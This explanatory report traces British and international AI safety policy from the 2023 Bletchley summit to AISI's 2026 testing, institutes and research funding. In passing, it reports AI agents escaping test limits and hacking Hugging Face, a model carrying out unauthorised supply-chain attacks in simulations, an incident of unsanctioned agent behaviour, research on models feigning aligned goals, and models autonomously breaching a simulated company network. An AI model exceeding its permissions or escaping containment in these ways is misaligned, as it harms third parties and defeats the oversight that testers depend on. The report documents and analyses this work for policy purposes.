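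The advisory board leaned towards national security. Its members included Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but also the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security, was also a member. Ord had asked for a new official of that rank to take charge of extreme risks, but Collins was an existing official with a different brief.

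The taskforce did much of its technical work through partners, and had eleven by the end of October. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Apollo Research studied whether a model might appear to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyberattacks, and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on the social effects of models. Several partners had money or staff from effective altruism, though Trail of Bits and the RAND research institute were established well outside it.

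At first the researchers borrowed computing power from the data science team in Downing Street. They were also due to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for the University of Bristol as part of a new AI Research Resource. Hogarth justified this by pointing to a "compute divide" between researchers in industry and those in universities and government. *Future Proof* had made the same case when it asked for £35 million a year of free computing. The Research Resource was much bigger, with funding of £300 million by November, and researchers outside government could use it too. But ministers had announced its first funding in the March Budget, before the taskforce turned towards safety, and they also wanted the resource to support science and economic growth.

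The taskforce gained access to the companies' models more slowly than Sunak's speeches suggested. In June he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" for safety research. On 26 October he said that companies had already trusted Britain with privileged access, but four days later Hogarth wrote that his team had been working with the companies since June "to secure" it. By the summit the taskforce had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It did not yet have a standing system for examining each new model before release, and building one became the first task of the institute that replaced it.

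### Was this the AI Risk Unit?

In January 2021 Ord estimated that his proposed AI Risk Unit would cost £260,000 a year. The taskforce's £100 million was about 385 times that annual cost, and twelve times what he had requested for all his reforms together. The larger sum does not by itself show that ministers granted his request.

However, Ord's figure is the yearly cost of three officials, while the £100 million was "initial start-up funding" with no stated period. If it had to last four years, it would come to £25 million a year, or 96 times the unit's yearly cost.

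The taskforce's work was also different, since Hogarth hired researchers to examine models, while Ord's officials would have coordinated other people's efforts. Something much closer to Ord's unit appeared that September, when ministers told Parliament they had set up a central function to "identify, measure and monitor" AI risks, using expertise from across government, industry and universities. They presented it as a step in carrying out their March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation.

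The April announcement is also hard to explain as a response to Ord, because ministers who wanted to grant his request would have had little reason to begin with public procurement and national competitiveness. Ord and his allies may have helped to change the purpose later, but the size of the budget is not evidence that they did, because Sunak had set the amount before he assigned the money to safety.

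### Sunak's case for testing without new laws

Sunak gave his fullest explanation on 26 October at the Royal Society, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). His government had just published a paper on frontier AI that drew on intelligence assessments. He warned that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks and fraud, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then read out the extinction statement.

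He told the public not to lose sleep over that last danger and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and the people building the technology were worried. Like Ord's case for acting despite uncertain odds, this argument does not depend on longtermism. When Sunak mentioned future generations, he meant children and grandchildren, as politicians ordinarily do.

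Sunak also said that developers had a motive to build the best model fastest, so the country should not leave them "marking their own homework". He argued that only a government could properly judge a risk to national security. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first learn to test models through a new AI Safety Institute (AISI).

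Learning before legislating made some sense, because a badly informed law might have required useless tests. But AISI would depend on the companies for the access it needed to learn. A company with something to hide could offer less access, and Sunak proposed no legal power to demand more.

### What the countries signed at Bletchley Park

The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. About 150 people took part. The 28 countries represented and the European Union agreed the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

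The signatories began with the benefits of AI and its familiar problems, such as bias and threats to privacy. They then discussed general-purpose models, and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, that were at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. These might cause harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

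The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies in response, including tests, public-sector expertise and more openness from companies, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They also resolved to support a network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

The Declaration meets Ord's call in *The Precipice* for international collaboration on safety. It also went further than the OECD and GPAI agreements of 2019 and 2020, which China had not joined. At Bletchley, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both signed a statement that alignment was a problem for governments.

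The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, however, accepted very few duties. They set no limit on what anyone could build, and they created no inspectorate or penalties. They qualified much of what they promised with phrases such as "as appropriate". Sunak fairly described the declaration as the first international statement on the nature of these risks.

One result of the summit was a report on the state of the science. Sunak had proposed a panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments give governments a common account of the evidence. The countries agreed to nominate experts, and Britain's technology department commissioned Bengio to chair the writing. This gave the researchers most worried about AI a respected platform, but subjected their work to scrutiny by advisers from countries with very different interests.

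### What the companies agreed about testing

A smaller meeting on the second day dealt mainly with pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. Ten countries, the European Union and ten named developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, attended. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part.

In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak described the result as a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautious. Those present "recognised the importance" of working together, and governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluated models developed in their countries, before and after release. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where that was safe,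 and work towards common standards "in due course".

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next versions of their models, and those attending agreed to work with AISI on testing before release. Seven companies had published their safety policies the week before the summit, so outsiders could at least compare their promises.

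The agreement left the most important choices to the developers. It did not specify how much access testers would get, how long they would have, or what result would count as a failure. No company promised to hold back a model that government testers found dangerous, and the summit made no rule against releasing one.

Some participants wanted more, and the summary lists what they asked for:

- legal force, in due course, for the existing voluntary commitments;
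- a presumption that certain models are dangerous until somebody proves them safe;
- government tests during training, when a developer can still change course;
- limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its operators;
- an infallible off-switch for AI used in critical infrastructure.

The participants put these off to later summits in South Korea and France. The second idea would have changed the most, because it moves the burden of proof to the developer. Under the Bletchley arrangement, a tester must find a danger and then persuade the developer to take it seriously. The proposed rule would have barred the developer from releasing anything until it had made its own case. On this point, some of the people at Bletchley went well beyond Ord's four recommendations.

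Governments had other choices. That same week, President Biden moved to compel large developers to disclose their safety test results. The British minister for AI, Jonathan Berry, called this "an extremely positive step" but would not confirm that Britain would do the same.

AISI opened on 2 November, chaired by Hogarth and advised by the taskforce's advisory board. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced partnerships with Singapore and the institute the United States was setting up. Sunak promised to fund the work for the rest of the decade.

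In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". Gill wrote that the package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier. He doubted that Britain could keep the lead, because the firms were mostly American and other governments might soon turn the voluntary arrangements into regulation of their own. He also thought that technical and commercial forces drove AI more than politics did, and that governments were "still playing catch-up".

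### The dispute over present and future harms

On 30 October, two days before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, organised the letter. The signatories named in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* include Amnesty International, Mozilla and international union federations. They objected to the summit's agenda and its guest list.

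The first complaint was that ministers had given too much attention to remote dangers. The signatories, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, wrote that AI was already harming people. They said an employer might fire someone on an algorithm's decision, a lender might profile an applicant unfairly by postcode, and police forces were using discredited methods to predict crime. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were themselves exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Earlier in the year, the editors of *Nature* had similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*.

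The complaint about attendance was partly about power. Companies whose products the summit discussed had seats, but most of the workers affected by those products did not, and companies that help to write rules can write them in their own favour. Clifford had explained that a small venue limited the numbers, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, but ministers still chose whom to invite. Waits of about three weeks for a British visa and the cost of travel also keep many people from poorer countries out of such meetings, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

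Ministers replied in the summit's official summary that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and that many participants wanted both tackled at once. Donelan had held a roundtable with civil-society groups, and some, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, attended the summit. The summit's programme covered elections, bias and inequality. Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa.

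Berry defended the narrower focus more directly in City AM's *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for 'safety of species'*. He argued that the summit should discuss frontier risks because nobody had yet dealt properly with them, while other bodies were already working on privacy and discrimination. He said he would "absolutely hate to see" large laboratories capture regulation, but that the firms with frontier models had to be in the discussion. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of subject, but it does much less to explain why unions had so little part, since a meeting about new dangers can still include people from outside the AI companies.

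#### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The letter drew on the wider claim that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm happening now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

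Headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the equivalent rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise could be chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

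One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the same correction. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, which suggests it was a fluke. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so the third experiment is weaker evidence about the British public than about the American public.

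The experiments also do not address much of the letter's complaint, because a participant can raise both ratings at once, whereas a minister who spends a day on one subject has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on official agendas, funding and expertise as unsettled. It contrasts the finding with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

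*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the usual distraction argument into separate claims, such as that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI or leads companies to steer public debate towards the future. For each claim, a critic has to show that the effect happened, that the talk caused it, and that work on present harms suffered as a result. The causation may run the other way. ChatGPT may have brought in the investment, and the rapid development that followed may then have made people more afraid.

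The taskforce's budget offers only limited support for the critics' argument. The £100 million was originally meant for building and buying AI, so when Sunak turned it towards safety, he mainly displaced plans for adoption, not a fund against discrimination or unfair dismissal. The critics have a stronger case on expertise. In early September 2023, just as the taskforce announced its advisory board, the government quietly disbanded the board that advised its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as Computer Weekly noted. That board's former interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, signed the letter to Sunak. The timing does not prove that one board replaced the other, but it gave people who worked on present harms a concrete reason to think they were losing their place in government.

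## The AI safety institutes since November 2023

Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 without legal powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries had similar bodies by November 2026. These state institutes examine the most capable models for dangerous abilities and tell developers and ministers what they find. Most do research and have no regulatory role, so they cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

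### From access to advice

An institute can test a released model through its public website, but by then criminals can use the model too. AISI therefore asks developers for access before release, ideally to a version with some safeguards switched off, so that its testers can measure the model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. The developer decides how much access to give and for how long. In the spring of 2024, several of the companies that had attended the Bletchley summit had still not given AISI access to an unreleased model. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

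The testers then look for dangerous abilities. They may start with expert-level questions and move on to long tasks in which the model uses software tools by itself. In its first two years, the AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, in fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. By December 2025, models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). A high score removes one reason to doubt that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work, but it does not prove that the model could.

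AISI also tests models' safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block harmful questions or answers. AISI's testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer anyway. MLex reported that every model they had tested by the end of 2025 was vulnerable. But the time an expert needed to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours would discourage a casual user, but probably not a well-organised group.

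AISI reports what it finds to the developer, if possible before release. The government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute was already helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems were widely used. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it had identified "dozens" of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious these were, since a full public description of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers.

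The last step is advising government, to which AISI has had unusually direct access. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said the speed of the technology, compared with that of the governments that had to respond to it, kept her up at night.

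### Testing an AI attacker on a simulated company

Test results that AISI published on 1 December 2026 show how these steps work together. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which testers can safely watch a model attempt an attack from beginning to end. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company.

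AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model could succeed there only through a weakness that the range's builders had not intended.

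*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, covers three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
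| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. AISI said they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third as long as its predecessor. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The simulation had no security staff who might have noticed an intruder at work for fifteen hours, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released version. They are better evidence of what someone who stole the model, or a customer who got round its safeguards, could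 do.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it within days. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, its highest level, and AISI said its results supported that rating. AISI's findings became public about two weeks after the release. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC then urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The evaluation therefore gave OpenAI a second opinion and the NCSC evidence for its advice, but OpenAI alone decided to release the model.

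### Budget, staff and a new name

AISI is a directorate of a government department. No statute created it, so ministers could close it or change its purpose without a new law. Its budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million, a yearly figure that is easier to compare with Ord's 2021 proposals than the taskforce's £100 million. It is eight times what he requested for all his reforms and about 250 times the yearly cost of his AI Risk Unit.

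Much of the money pays for work that Ord's three officials would have left to others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now has more than 100, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It recruited them on lower salaries than companies pay. Its published trend reports also keep ministers informed about how fast AI is improving, a job that *Future Proof* had priced at £600,000 a year.

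On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Three days earlier, the US Vice President, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The timing suggests that Kyle wanted an institute the new American administration could accept, although the emphasis on national security dated back to the taskforce's advisory board in 2023.

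Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which was mostly true of research on advanced models. Bias, however, was now outside the institute's main task, a loss for people who had criticised the Bletchley summit for neglecting discrimination. AISI continued to study some effects on society, and *Science* published its large experiments on how AI models persuade people. AISI also kept alignment on its list of research subjects, along with control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if its aims are wrong.

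By 2026, AISI was testing directly for misaligned behaviour. On 28 September it published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other people rely on. The model did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. This evaluation is much closer to Ord's concern about unaligned AI than a test of whether a model can help a criminal, because the model did something its user had not asked for.

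Such tests are risky because the testers run very capable models with safeguards off. The AI Security Institute published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests. On 1 October 2026 the institute described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. Ord had listed secure containment as a research topic in 2020, and by 2026 government testers needed it for their daily work.

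### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's reliance on developers to share their models voluntarily became a political problem in September 2026. Early that month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the report in the House of Commons, and Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

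On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted one reason for the request, "because they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

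The security argument has some force. If a new model can find weaknesses in a government's computers, the government will want to repair them before anybody else has the model. But Britain has the same interest in its own computers, and under a rule that America goes first, it would have to wait to repair them. The argument about nationality would apply to every future model from those companies, however secure American systems became.

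The companies did not object to a request from the White House, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico. Anthropic then limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The first refusal came before the reported White House request, so American pressure may not explain both.

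On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give Britain early access without offending the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the loss of access and its return, but they are counting from one newspaper report to the other, so the actual interruption may have been slightly longer or shorter.

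The dispute probably did little practical damage. AISI published its alignment test of GPT-6 Astra while the dispute was going on, and in November it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But Britain had no legal remedy while the request stood. The governments and ten developers that discussed testing at Bletchley had also not planned for one of those governments asking its own companies to stop cooperating with another government.

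### The letter of 29 November

Seven weeks after access returned, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page assessment, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). His office and AISI published it the next day. The directors told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

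The directors' main worry was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more of the research, which can then produce more capable AI. If this loop needed no human intervention, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months". People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and progress could slow down or speed up. But faster research would leave less time to measure what a new model can do and to develop protections.

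They also had measurements of how quickly AI was improving at cyberattacks. AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time it would take a person. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. At the newer rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the earlier rate. The strongest models released since February were improving faster still.

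Burnham read the directors' conclusion to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, The Straits Times reported. The directors stressed how unsure they were, but believed that if development continues as it is, AI may improve faster than people learn to supervise and control it. Burnham called this a dangerous tipping point and said he would seek an agreement at the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

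The statement that nobody has shown the safety techniques will work on stronger models is easier to defend than the forecast, because it could be true even if the techniques do work. The forecast depends on how far companies can automate research, and the directors admitted they knew little about that. An institute that studies AI risk also has some interest in ministers taking the risk seriously. Still, three years after Sunak told the public in 2023 not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, the government's own testers were telling Burnham that it could happen on the current course.

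### The American institute

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency of the Commerce Department. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, about an eighth of AISI's budget for 2025–26. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

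In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept the voluntary testing, focused on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and made CAISI the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

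Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other and kept testing for threats to national security. The September 2026 request suggests that the White House had come to value such reviews, because it was willing to delay an ally's tests until American agencies had finished theirs. But it treated early access as a national advantage, whereas the countries at Bletchley had talked of sharing results.

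### Institutes elsewhere

Other governments used the same label for quite different bodies:

| Place | Body and starting year | Form | Can it demand access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Office in a government technology agency | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Part of a state research institute | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | University research centre | No |
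| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Government office with C$50 million over five years | No |
| France | INESIA, 2025 | Partnership of existing state bodies | No |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, 2025 | Network of universities and other partners | No |
| European Union | AI Office, 2024 | Part of the European Commission | Yes, with fines from August 2026 |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Network of existing research organisations | No, though a separate regulator vets public chatbots |

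Unlike the other institutes, the EU's AI Office enforces a law as well as studying models. France and China mostly grouped existing organisations under a common name, so counting institutes overstates how much new testing capacity governments have created. AISI remains the largest government team in the field, and others have learned from it. After AISI tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, the UK technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to work with the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

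### Protection without legal powers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective". They cite the vulnerabilities it has found, the specialists it has brought into government, and Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which other national institutes use, including the American one. These are real achievements, but they don't show how much harm AISI has prevented, since nobody can count the attacks that companies prevented by repairing safeguards.

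Voluntary cooperation may also produce better tests than compulsion. A willing company can lend its engineers, explain how a model works and supply a version without safeguards, while a company under a legal order might hand over only the minimum. Sunak's reason for waiting was that governments should first understand the technology. That reason is weaker now than in 2023, because AISI has since studied more than 30 systems.

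The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the opposing case on 18 November 2026. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory powers over access and no power to halt a deployment.

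The September dispute had already shown the problem with access. After OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked ministers what companies were obliged to report about incidents. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. AISI and OpenAI agreed on how capable GPT-6.2 Astra was, so the test of that model did not show what would happen if they disagreed.

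A law giving AISI access to models would not by itself let it block the release of a dangerous one, so the committee treats access and the power to stop a release as separate gaps. British law also has limited reach, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would help prevent harm from products used there, but an attacker abroad could still use a model sold elsewhere to attack a British hospital.

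AISI can give defenders time without any new powers, because its tests of closed models show what may soon be possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. In AISI's cyber tests, two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stays this short, organisations have less than a year after a warning such as the Zero Energy result to repair their systems. AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made since February 2026.

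## Public money for AI safety research

AISI's tests can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safe takes research. Two of Ord's four recommendations on AI are for such research, one on alignment and one on other aspects of safety. In 2021 Ord and colleagues made a similar request to British ministers but did not name a sum. Governments have paid for both kinds of work since 2023, but on a much smaller scale than their announcements suggest.

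### How to count the money

Ministers use "AI safety" to describe spending with very different aims. A grant to find out why models deceive their users pays for alignment research. A team that tests whether a model can hack a network measures a danger, while a centre that uses AI to find security flaws in hospital software helps prevent attacks. A fund that helps companies adopt trustworthy AI is mainly industrial policy. Governments may have good reasons to pay for all of these, but only the grant clearly funds the alignment research Ord requested. His request on further aspects of safety is broad enough to include some of the others.

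Britain's largest research programme in this field has £59 million over three and a half years, or about £17 million a year. Comparing the full £59 million with another body's annual budget makes the programme look more than three times too big.

Funders often pool their money, and ministers tend to announce the combined total. A company's share may include credits for using its own models, which can't pay a researcher's salary and may cost the company less than their face value. Officials also announce the same money both when they launch a fund and when they award the grants, so adding up the press releases counts it twice.

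### The main programmes

| Programme | Sum | Period | Purpose | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9 million in the first year | Call opened in February 2023 | Reliable machine learning | 11 projects |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Mathematical proof of safety, now mainly for cybersecurity | University and company teams |
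| AISI's Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 a project | Opened in March 2025 | AI security and safeguards | Universities and non-profits |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | About £27 million | Launched in July 2025, grants in February 2026 | Alignment | 60 projects in eight countries |

The AI Security Institute lists the Canadian and Australian safety institutes among the Alignment Project's backers. Canada and Singapore also fund some research at home through their own institutes. An institute's budget also covers testing and administration, so it is not a measure of research spending. The programmes in the table therefore give only a minimum for worldwide public spending on this research.

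The American programme came first, before the open letter on pausing AI and before Britain announced its taskforce. On 27 February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in American universities, invited proposals in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory that received one of the grants, reported that the first $10.9 million went to 11 projects, or about $1 million each.

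The government paid for only part of this. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. If all of that money went into the first round, donors supplied 46% of that round's funding and American taxpayers supplied the rest, about $5.9 million. If NSF kept some for the second round, which closed in January 2024, taxpayers paid a larger share of the first.

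One of the projects ExecutiveGov described is on distributional reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring the highest average reward, but a good average can hide a rare disaster. The distributional version estimates the whole range of results, so designers can make the system avoid actions with a small chance of a very bad outcome. Another project uses written specifications to guide what a system learns. This work is closer to robustness, one of the four fields in *Future Proof*, than to research on what goals a very capable system will have. It helps a system pursue its goal safely but does little if the goal is wrong.

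Two smaller British schemes also mostly fund work on other problems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute's first scheme supported 20 projects on how AI might disrupt systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, funding research on cyberattacks, misuse and ways to stop people from bypassing models' safeguards.

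### What the Alignment Project pays for

The Alignment Project comes closest to what Ord requested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and by February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had expert reviewers and a board assess the full proposals. It funded 60 projects, with an average grant of about £450,000.

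One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system called Scientist AI. A model trained on web text learns facts, opinions and bad behaviour together. LawZero wants to record where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can tell facts from opinions. It also divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning few aims of its own, because such aims would give it an incentive to deceive.

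If this works, people could use a very capable system without having to trust all of it. The researchers still have to show that the checker can catch a more capable partner's mistakes, and that the conversation between the two reflects the reasoning that produced the answer.

Another team includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people who follow their own interests still produce a good result, and on information design, the study of who should know what. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. They are also studying when erasing what a system learned in one task before it starts the next gives people more control, an option an employer doesn't have with a human negotiator who has heard a rival's offer. Erasing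 that knowledge would presumably also make the system less useful.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its errors are small, but many different settings produce small errors, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. Two models might therefore do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, so in principle researchers could calculate which kinds of solution are likely. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test it at a meaningful scale and to see whether they can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones, though that would still require a way to tell the two kinds apart.

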